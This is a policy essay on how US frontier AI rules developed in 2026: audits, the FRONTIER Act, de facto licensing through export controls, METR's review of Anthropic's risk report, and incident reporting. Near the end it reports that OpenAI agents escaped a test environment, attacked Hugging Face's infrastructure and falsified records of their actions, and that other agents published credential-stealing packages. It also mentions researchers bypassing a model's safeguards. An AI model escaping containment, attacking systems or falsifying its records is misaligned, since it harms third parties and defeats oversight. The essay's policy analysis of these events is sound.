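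Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which would indicate how thorough an audit was and how much confidence to place in its conclusions. The levels don't set a standard for how safe a model should be. At the lowest level, roughly the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the top two not yet feasible.

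The paper's many contributors include Ball, Ramakrishnan, Weil and Lauren Wagner of the Abundance Institute, where Chilson works. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it. Still, people who disagree sharply about liability were willing to work together on auditing.

### The federal drafts

A bill before Congress would give some verifiers their own criterion. It began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, titled *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They released it for comment on June 4, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The reaction was mixed at best. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the House Commission on AI and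 the Innovation Economy refused to support it the same day, and that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called its override of state laws a "non-starter".

On July 23 the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

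| | SB 315 | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Never introduced in this form | Pending in committee |
| Who needs outside checks | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Developers that spent $1 billion on AI in three years, with more checks above $10 billion |
| Who does the checking | Any qualified independent auditor | A federally licensed verifier | Any qualified independent auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the biggest spenders |
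| How often | Every year | Every six months | Audit every year, licensed verifier's report at least every six months |
| Compliance with own framework | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Adequacy of safeguards | Not checked | Checked | Checked for the biggest spenders |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) pairs its spending thresholds with revenue tests of $50 million and $5 billion over the same three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds, which would exempt more companies, but could not lower them.

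The Under Secretary would also license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The June draft would have revoked a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception for a verifier that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out.

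A verifier would mainly audit and could not stop a release. It would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about any recommended corrections. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

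The bill also deals with an early shortage of verifiers. The largest developers would have a year to hire one, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed an organisation with room for clients. After that, a developer without a verifier could be fined up to $1 million a day, so a later shortage might still hurt developers.

Licensed verifiers would have immunity from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. Only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those injured or killed, could sue, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection of this kind, few organisations might accept the work, because missing one danger could bankrupt them. But with this immunity, verifiers' main reason to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence.

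The criterion itself could let a developer skip precautions that are worth their cost. A verifier would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose the model discussed earlier, with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm, brings the economy $20 billion a year. Its benefits would be 100 times its expected harm of $200 million. On a literal reading, the verifier could approve the developer's safeguards without the $60 million precaution, even though the precaution would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The model would pass even with a 5 percent annual chance of disaster, because its expected harm would be $10 billion, still less than its benefits.

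A negligence court would more likely ask whether the precaution was worth its cost, so in this example existing liability could require more care than the federal standard. The Under Secretary could tighten the test in practice, since the bill calls for rules on minimum requirements for frameworks and for verifiers' assessments. Verifiers would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and the estimates of two honest verifiers could easily differ by a factor of ten.

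### Credible disclosure or a demand for standards

A free-market analyst could accept audits as a way to make disclosure believable. In the earlier example about evidence, disclosure saved $3.5 billion a year if developers' reports revealed a real danger half the time. If audits raised that to 80 percent, the saving would be $5.6 billion. The extra $2.1 billion is far more than the cost of a handful of audits at $5 million each. SB 315 fits this view well because the auditor can't delay a release or reject a framework. But checking compliance adds little if the framework doesn't address the danger, as when a company has made no promises about hacking.

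Auditors would also have reason to want government to write more detailed standards. An auditor who must sign a statement about "appropriate testing" will want an official definition of "appropriate", to defend the judgement later and to resist clients who argue for a lenient reading. Developers that already test heavily might want the definition too, so that rivals couldn't get as clean a report with less testing. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies, and would give government final approval over its standards.

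The federal proposals go further in this direction. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would review them every year, so developers would no longer fully control the content of their own frameworks. The June draft was more explicit, listing "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for assessing and reducing risk among the possible subjects of federal rules. Rules on methods would bring back the detailed control that Ball wanted to avoid.

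Audits will probably increase demand for standards, but government doesn't have to write all of them. Ball's private bodies could write competing ones, and the severity scores that Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed could give auditors a common scale without a new statute. Whether free-market analysts rank an audit law close to disclosure therefore depends largely on who writes the criteria. SB 315 leaves most of them to developers, while the FRONTIER Act would let a federal official set the minimum.

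## Why licensing is placed near the top

Unlike an auditor in Illinois, an official who issues licences can stop a developer from releasing a model.

Most proposals for an AI licence borrow from how the FDA regulates medicines. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Because the regulator can refuse, and usually wants more proof than the firm itself would need, the firm tests more, and in the way the regulator prefers. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's good opinion. Most of the cost comes from the testing rather than the decision. Frontier developers already run many such tests, so for them a licence would mainly add the wait and the risk of refusal.

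### The objections to approval

Free-market analysts object first that licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer. This matters most when nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, because whoever bears the burden then loses. Officials also have lopsided incentives. If they approve a model that later helps a gang attack a hospital, Congress will question them, but few people will notice a useful model they held back. The *Washington Examiner* made a similar complaint in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), which blames FDA approval for holding back promising medicines.

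Delay is especially expensive for developers of frontier models. Ball, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), explains that they recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model earned revenue evenly over six months before a rival overtook it, a 30-day wait would cost the developer a sixth of that revenue, and a 90-day wait would cost half. Queues could lengthen the delay. Chilson points out that developers once released six models within three months. An agency that could handle only two 90-day reviews at a time would have fallen four models behind in that period. The loss to any one company is smaller if its American rivals have to wait too, but users still go without the model, and foreign developers gain time.

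Lyons adds that licensing protects established companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can, and he recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He also expects licence conditions to make products more alike, leaving companies with fewer ways to compete. As with disclosure, the point about cost is weaker if the law covers only frontier models. Waiting is a more serious problem for a newcomer, because an established developer can keep selling its older models during a review, while a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

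Lyons's most fundamental objection is that officials cannot make the judgment that licensing requires. He draws on his AEI colleague Bronwyn Howell, who distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't know what might go wrong. A drug has a fixed chemical structure, but a language model responds to an almost unlimited range of requests. Developers with full access to their models still can't eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons therefore thinks a government certificate could reduce some risks but would give the public a false sense of security.

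Carpenter and Ezell share much of this concern, though they take no position on whether approval works well even for medicines. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage. AI regulators have no comparable list of likely harms. Customers can also modify a model after its release, so it may be unclear when an approved model has become a new one. Tests tend to cover the dangers people have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

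But Lyons's argument also counts against his own alternative. If nobody can predict what a model will do, a developer's internal tests aren't much more reliable than a government's. Yet he praises Anthropic for discovering Mythos's hacking ability through internal tests, which suggests that testing can reveal at least some dangers before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published in the online law journal Just Security, makes this case for cybersecurity. Officials could set a fairly objective threshold, because a software flaw either exists or doesn't, and a model either exploits it or fails. Such a test measures what a model can do, but it is much harder to determine whether the developer's safeguards will stop criminals from using that ability.

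The remaining objection is that licensing could give officials influence over speech. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that an official who controls a release date can ask for concessions that have nothing to do with safety. A company losing $10 million a day might well agree to change how its chatbot discusses the president, and the public might never find out. Few drug companies face that sort of pressure, because their products don't discuss politics. The objection is strongest when officials have wide discretion over approval, so a statute could limit the danger by listing the grounds for refusal and requiring officials to publish their reasons.

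### Harms that nobody can undo

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that some harms are permanent. The lawsuits Lyons favours can make a developer pay to repair a hospital's computers, but they can't bring back thousands of people killed by an engineered virus. A delay is much easier to put right, since a developer that waits a month can still release the model.

ICLE's argument about option value can therefore support licensing as well as oppose it, since a release can be as hard to undo as a rule. The case for licensing is most persuasive for models that anyone can download, because no government order can recall the copies. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the government could allow its release and order a shutdown if something went wrong. But a shutdown would come too late if a user had already learned the missing step in making a biological weapon.

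Just Security adds that a voluntary programme cannot bind a developer that doesn't want to take part. The programme might work well with today's cooperative companies but fail to stop a reckless one, or one that later stops cooperating.

Suppose licensing requires a 30-day review that costs the economy $300 million per model and catches half of the flaws that would otherwise lead to a $200 billion disaster. If one model in 1,000 has such a flaw, each review prevents $100 million of expected harm, a third of what it costs. If one in 100 does, each review prevents $1 billion. The review pays for itself once more than three models in 1,000 have the flaw, but nobody can estimate the figure that precisely. People who want licensing would rather risk an unnecessary delay than an irreversible disaster. Free-market analysts reply that this reasoning could justify licensing almost any product if regulators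 imagined a bad enough outcome. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can describe a horrific scenario.

Requiring approval before release would also miss some disasters, because thieves could steal an unreleased model and use it, whereas a drug that fails its trials can sit safely on a shelf. Regulators could close that gap by requiring approval before a developer trains a model, but that law would be much more restrictive.

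### From Mythos to a secret framework

The American argument about licensing AI was mostly hypothetical until June 2026. It became practical because of Mythos, a model that Anthropic said in April could exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, then suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security reports.

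The White House prepared something much milder, an executive order with a voluntary review of up to 90 days. It called off the May 21 signing ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning and passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The two law scholars thought that cancelling the order made overreach more likely, because the White House would have to improvise under intense political pressure if a serious AI cyberattack came.

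Trump signed a revised order on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days.

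The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over 30 days to sell it widely. Many summaries, including ICLE's, describe the period less precisely as 30 days before release.

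The order also says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft already contained this disclaimer, although Just Security describes it as a late addition. The disclaimer gives developers limited protection. It applies to only one section of the order, so it doesn't restrict the government's powers under other laws. Another clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer could not sue to enforce the disclaimer.

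CSIS, a Washington think tank, considered the order light-touch and doubted it would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. In ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Stout praised the order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that a review based on secret tests could "grow teeth later". He compared it with the 1990s export controls on encryption, which he thought had protected established companies and slowed innovation in the name of security.

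Export controls returned ten days later. On June 9 Anthropic had released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either version. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

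According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the department acted after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published neither its letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had overreacted. The dispute was about how well the safeguards worked, which Just Security's proposed test of hacking ability wouldn't have measured.

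The legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department regularly sends companies private letters saying they need an export licence, mostly for sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security found no precedent for a letter as broad as the one to Anthropic (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The department had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet did not count as an export, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

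Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary.

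The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and withdrew its controls on both versions on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic admitted would block more harmless programming requests. GPT-5.6 got what Axios called a green light for a broad launch on July 8.

The White House finished its testing framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Sources told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It left out open models, for which the argument about irreversible harm is strongest. Fortune (2026) reported that the large companies that met at the White House on August 4 had agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret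 AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly missed the preview too. The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Whether this was licensing

For 18 days, part of this was licensing in the strict sense, because the June 12 letter legally required a licence for foreign access. The letter didn't forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, but Anthropic couldn't serve them without violating the letter. "De facto licensing" is the better term for domestic users and for GPT-5.6.

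Ball, who now works for OpenAI, had described the order that way as soon as Trump signed it. By June 26 he considered his prediction correct, and complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that even the administration didn't seem to know what a company had to do to get approval. Rinehart's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime". Rinehart emphasises that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. He concludes that the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to change its safety practices. If he is right, the government was influencing the safety methods that a disclosure law leaves to the developer.

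The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached much the same diagnosis in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries most that officials could secretly play favourites, for example by naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

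CSIS wrote its contrary assessment before June 12, and later events counted against its prediction that little would change. Its reading of the order's text still holds up fairly well. The order gave the government no new power to block a release, and the Commerce Department relied on older export laws, which would have remained in force if the order had been repealed. Stout had expected the review programme itself to become more coercive, but the coercion came through export controls before the programme existed.

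Two cases are also thin evidence of a permanent system. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, so the June letter may partly reflect that dispute. Londoño argues that the episode taught developers to expect retaliation if they refuse supposedly voluntary tests. But Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic may have released the model without explicit approval, but it hadn't refused to cooperate. OpenAI's case is better evidence of de facto licensing, because OpenAI had no comparable dispute and still restricted its launch on request, just after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

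### A statute compared with a voluntary programme

Londoño (2026) opposes an FDA for AI, but in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* he prefers the FDA to this arrangement in several respects. The FDA has to base its decisions on technical evidence about specific risks, while the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic also had to negotiate in private, with no formal appeal. A statute would define which penalties officials could use, whereas nobody in the industry had expected export controls. Ball makes a similar comparison in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, noting that the law lists the grounds on which the FDA may reject a drug and that a company can challenge the decision within the agency and then in court.

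The table compares a hypothetical approval statute, written along the lines that Londoño describes, with federal practice in the summer of 2026.

| Burden | Approval statute with a 30-day limit | Federal practice, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Always required | Required by law only under the June export controls |
| Control over method | Depends on published tests | Negotiated in private |
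| Cost | Testing and an application | Testing, plus the staff and computing power that Anthropic promised the government |
| Delay | Up to 30 days | 19 days offline for Fable 5, and 12 days from preview to green light for GPT-5.6 |
| Burden of proof | The developer must pass a known test | The developer must satisfy officials without knowing the test |
| Discretion | Limited to the grounds in the statute | Very wide |
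| Difficulty of undoing | Appeal to a court | Private talks, or a lawsuit over export powers |

Neither system is more restrictive in every row of the table, so the comparison doesn't show that one is more restrictive overall. The informal system caused a delay of 19 days, less than the 30 days the statute would allow for a review. At $10 million of revenue a day, 19 days offline would defer $190 million, and a full 30-day review would defer $300 million.

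But a developer planning its next release can't count on another short delay. Suppose it expects a 90 percent chance of a 15-day wait and a 10 percent chance of a 180-day wait. The average wait is 31.5 days, which would defer $315 million, slightly more than under the statute. The long wait would defer $1.8 billion, which could ruin a company that had borrowed to train the model. A recall also does damage that a delay before launch doesn't, because customers have already built products around the model.

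Secrecy also weakens the benefits of review. In *Cato's Londoño* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño asks how people can know a model is safe if they see neither the tests nor the results. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm after government approval. A statute could settle that question, but under an unpublished framework the courts would have to decide it.

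Free-market analysts still have one good reason to prefer the informal system. A new president could drop it in a day, while licensing laws tend to stay on the books. A law could also be badly written. If Congress let officials reject any model that posed an "unreasonable" risk, with no deadline and no appeal, developers would face the broad official discretion of the informal system under a law that is harder to remove. Londoño's preference for legislation therefore depends on Congress writing clear limits and the courts enforcing them.

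A rule's place in the ranking can't be determined by its legal form alone. The June order is formally voluntary, which would put it near the light end with NIST's guidance, but a developer also has to consider what officials could do if it declined to take part. The law firm Skadden warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that such a developer might lose government contracts or early access to other companies' models. For a company that could accept those losses, the programme would be voluntary in practice. After June 12, a frontier developer also had to consider that the government might take its main product off the market.

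## Why safety advocates say disclosure is not enough

Safety advocates, who want public rules to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, don't generally defend the informal system of 2026 either. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the June restrictions a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", much as Ball and Londoño do. But ARI wants Congress to replace that system with binding safety standards and government examiners. It thinks a law that only makes developers publish their plans would leave the public unprotected.

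### How a published report could prevent harm

Publishing a report doesn't change the model it describes, so disclosure prevents harm only if the report is true and complete enough to reveal the danger, someone can interpret it, and someone with the power or incentive to act on it does so in time.

Disclosure usually works for restaurant hygiene grades because an inspector has checked the kitchen, anyone can understand a letter grade, and the diner who might get sick can leave before ordering. A safety framework for a frontier model is harder to understand, and the people most at risk often can't act on it. A patient whose hospital uses the model, for example, isn't the developer's customer and can't switch to another one.

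Disclosure prevents harm only if every condition holds, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that a report reveals a danger 90 percent of the time. If it does, there is an 80 percent chance that someone understands it, then a 30 percent chance that someone able to act wants to, then a 50 percent chance that they act in time. Disclosure would then prevent about 11 percent of the harm. Audits that made every report complete would raise this only to 12 percent, while a new power to intervene that raised the 30 percent to 90 would raise it to about 32 percent. Better information can therefore achieve little when nobody can act on it.

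ARI describes a hypothetical large developer that truthfully publishes a plan to do almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it doesn't consider the risk important. Under SB 53, the developer would have to address all ten required topics, but the act sets no minimum for what it promises. Anyone could understand the plan, but the California Attorney General could not sue over it because the developer would have told no lies and broken no promises. Its customers might even prefer a model that refused fewer requests.

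Others would have some power over this developer. Government agencies could refuse to buy from it, and insurers could charge it more. A patient could use the plan as evidence of negligence, but only after being injured, and the developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Legislators could pass a stricter law, but New York's frontier law, enacted in December 2025, takes effect more than a year later, and developers release new models much faster than that.

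Few companies would publish a plan that openly promised very little, because it would embarrass them, which suggests that disclosure does put some pressure on them. A weak plan would more realistically rely on vague promises of "appropriate testing". It might attract less criticism than a blunt plan because outsiders would find it harder to tell how little the developer had promised.

### ARI's objection to a national SB 53

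ARI published its critique in November 2025, when SB 53 was a possible model for federal law. It called the act a good first step for transparency but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. Without routine verification, it argued, California would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would probably catch only fairly egregious violations. The act also doesn't require a developer to reduce a catastrophic risk that it discovers in a model already in use. The developer's own framework might require this, but only if the developer chose to include it.

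Another of ARI's objections applies mainly to Congress. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so it can probably update SB 53 when the technology changes, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members want to. ARI therefore wanted any federal version of SB 53 to let an agency change which models the law covers and which incidents developers must report. It also wanted federal experts to have emergency powers.

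ARI presented New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, as a stronger alternative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows that this version barred developers from deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul then made her approval conditional on an amendment. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, the amendment became law in March 2026 and made New York's law closely match California's.

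New York's final law still addresses one of ARI's concerns. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules directly, for example to require more reporting, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

### What METR found behind a published report

Anthropic, which discloses more than the law requires, provides the best evidence on whether published reports can be trusted. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covered several severe risks, including automated research and development. The concern is that AI systems that help build their successors could produce dangerous abilities faster than safeguards or laws can keep up. Anthropic rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026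 Risk Report* (2026).

According to the public version of the report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that AI's automation of research caused the increase. A reader of the public version could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

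METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read a private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

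The public wording was therefore consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably not help here, because Anthropic could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

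METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the work Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

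The same day, METR published its wider findings in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

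Even with those figures, "a factor of 2" can mean different things. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic would then be progressing twice as fast as before, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described the August claim as a comparison with the pace without AI, while the threshold uses a comparison with the earlier pace. By October, a statement about one comparison could have been true while the other gave cause for alarm.

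METR's readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could report where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow the work down.

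A committee of the British House of Commons asked to see the missing evidence, but on December 4 Anthropic refused to give it the full assessment. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, pointed out that the committee could receive the material in confidence and asked for it by December 11. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

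The case shows that a company can publish a long and candid report, state its best guess accurately, and still give readers the wrong impression of how close it is to its own warning level. Only someone with the private version could have discovered this. Outside verification also doesn't necessarily let the public check a claim, since here the public mostly had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

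METR (2026) had also found the evidence in Anthropic's previous report, from February, inadequate to support its conclusion that automated R&D posed very low risk. One problem was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence supported it.

Two reports from one company can't establish how often developers understate risks. Anthropic invited METR's review, and companies that don't invite evaluators may publish better or worse reports. The redactions may not be typical. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another part of the August report, and Anthropic removed nothing, although it could have vetoed the review. It is also unclear from the case whether Anthropic meant to reassure readers or simply rounded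 the wrong way. Since METR considered the catastrophic risk low, the case provides little evidence about whether anyone would have acted in time if the risk had been high.

The August report also contained useful bad news. Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, and so judged one kind of chemical and biological risk to be worse than it had before. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* because the company revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to.

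### Incidents that developers may not have to report

Risk reports depend heavily on a developer's judgement. Incident reports should be more objective, because they describe past events, but the law often doesn't require them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and some falsified records of their actions. OpenAI told the public and the European Union's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues that the legal duty to report was far from clear. The disclosure therefore may not show that the EU's rules work better than America's.

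The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents". Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition covers deaths and serious injuries, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and property here seems to mean physical objects.

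The European Commission interprets the definition to include serious cybersecurity breaches, as does a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, but neither interpretation binds the courts. It is also uncertain how far the act covers models that a company uses only internally. The main attacker was such a model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The case for reporting was stronger because one of OpenAI's publicly released models also took part.

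OpenAI did not report another incident to the AI Office. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report it.

American developers have more room to stay silent. SB 53 generally requires them to report theft of a model's weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt. The act's separate category for deceptive models might cover the Hugging Face attack, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The institute doubts that a developer can confidently judge whether it did.

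Even when an incident qualifies, California may not learn much. The developer must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, state whether it involved internal use, and provide a "short and plain" description. The act doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or warn other developers that might have the same problem. New York requires reports within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days, but a faster report is useful only if it contains enough information and someone can respond.

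California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes. The institute would require reports of events that anyone can recognise, even if no one is hurt, such as the theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, or a model carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Officials could demand records and testimony, bring in outside experts, publish their findings and confidentially alert other companies.

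Most of these changes would improve disclosure without restricting what developers can build or release. A wider definition would produce more paperwork, but the cost is probably manageable. A developer that spent ten hours on each of 1,000 reports a year would pay $2 million at $200 an hour, about the cost of the public report in the earlier example. The power to investigate is more intrusive, but much less restrictive than the power to refuse a release. The gaps in incident reporting are therefore a good argument for better disclosure laws and a weaker one for licensing.

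### ARI's federal blueprint

ARI's own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company's safety framework would have to meet federal standards in five areas: chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; hacking; automated AI R&D; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers could contribute their expertise, but a regulator would decide what was adequate. The regulator could change the technical requirements at each review but could not accept a lower margin of safety than before.

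The table shows how the blueprint would strengthen each step between a report and a safer model.

| What has to happen | SB 53 | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| The report is true and complete | The law bans misleading statements, but nobody routinely checks | Government examiners check, and accredited private verifiers may later help |
| Someone can interpret it | Anyone can read the public documents, but no official has to assess them | Examiners test models and compare frameworks with federal standards |
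| Someone can act | The state can seek fines for violations, including broken promises | The government can also penalise inadequate safeguards |
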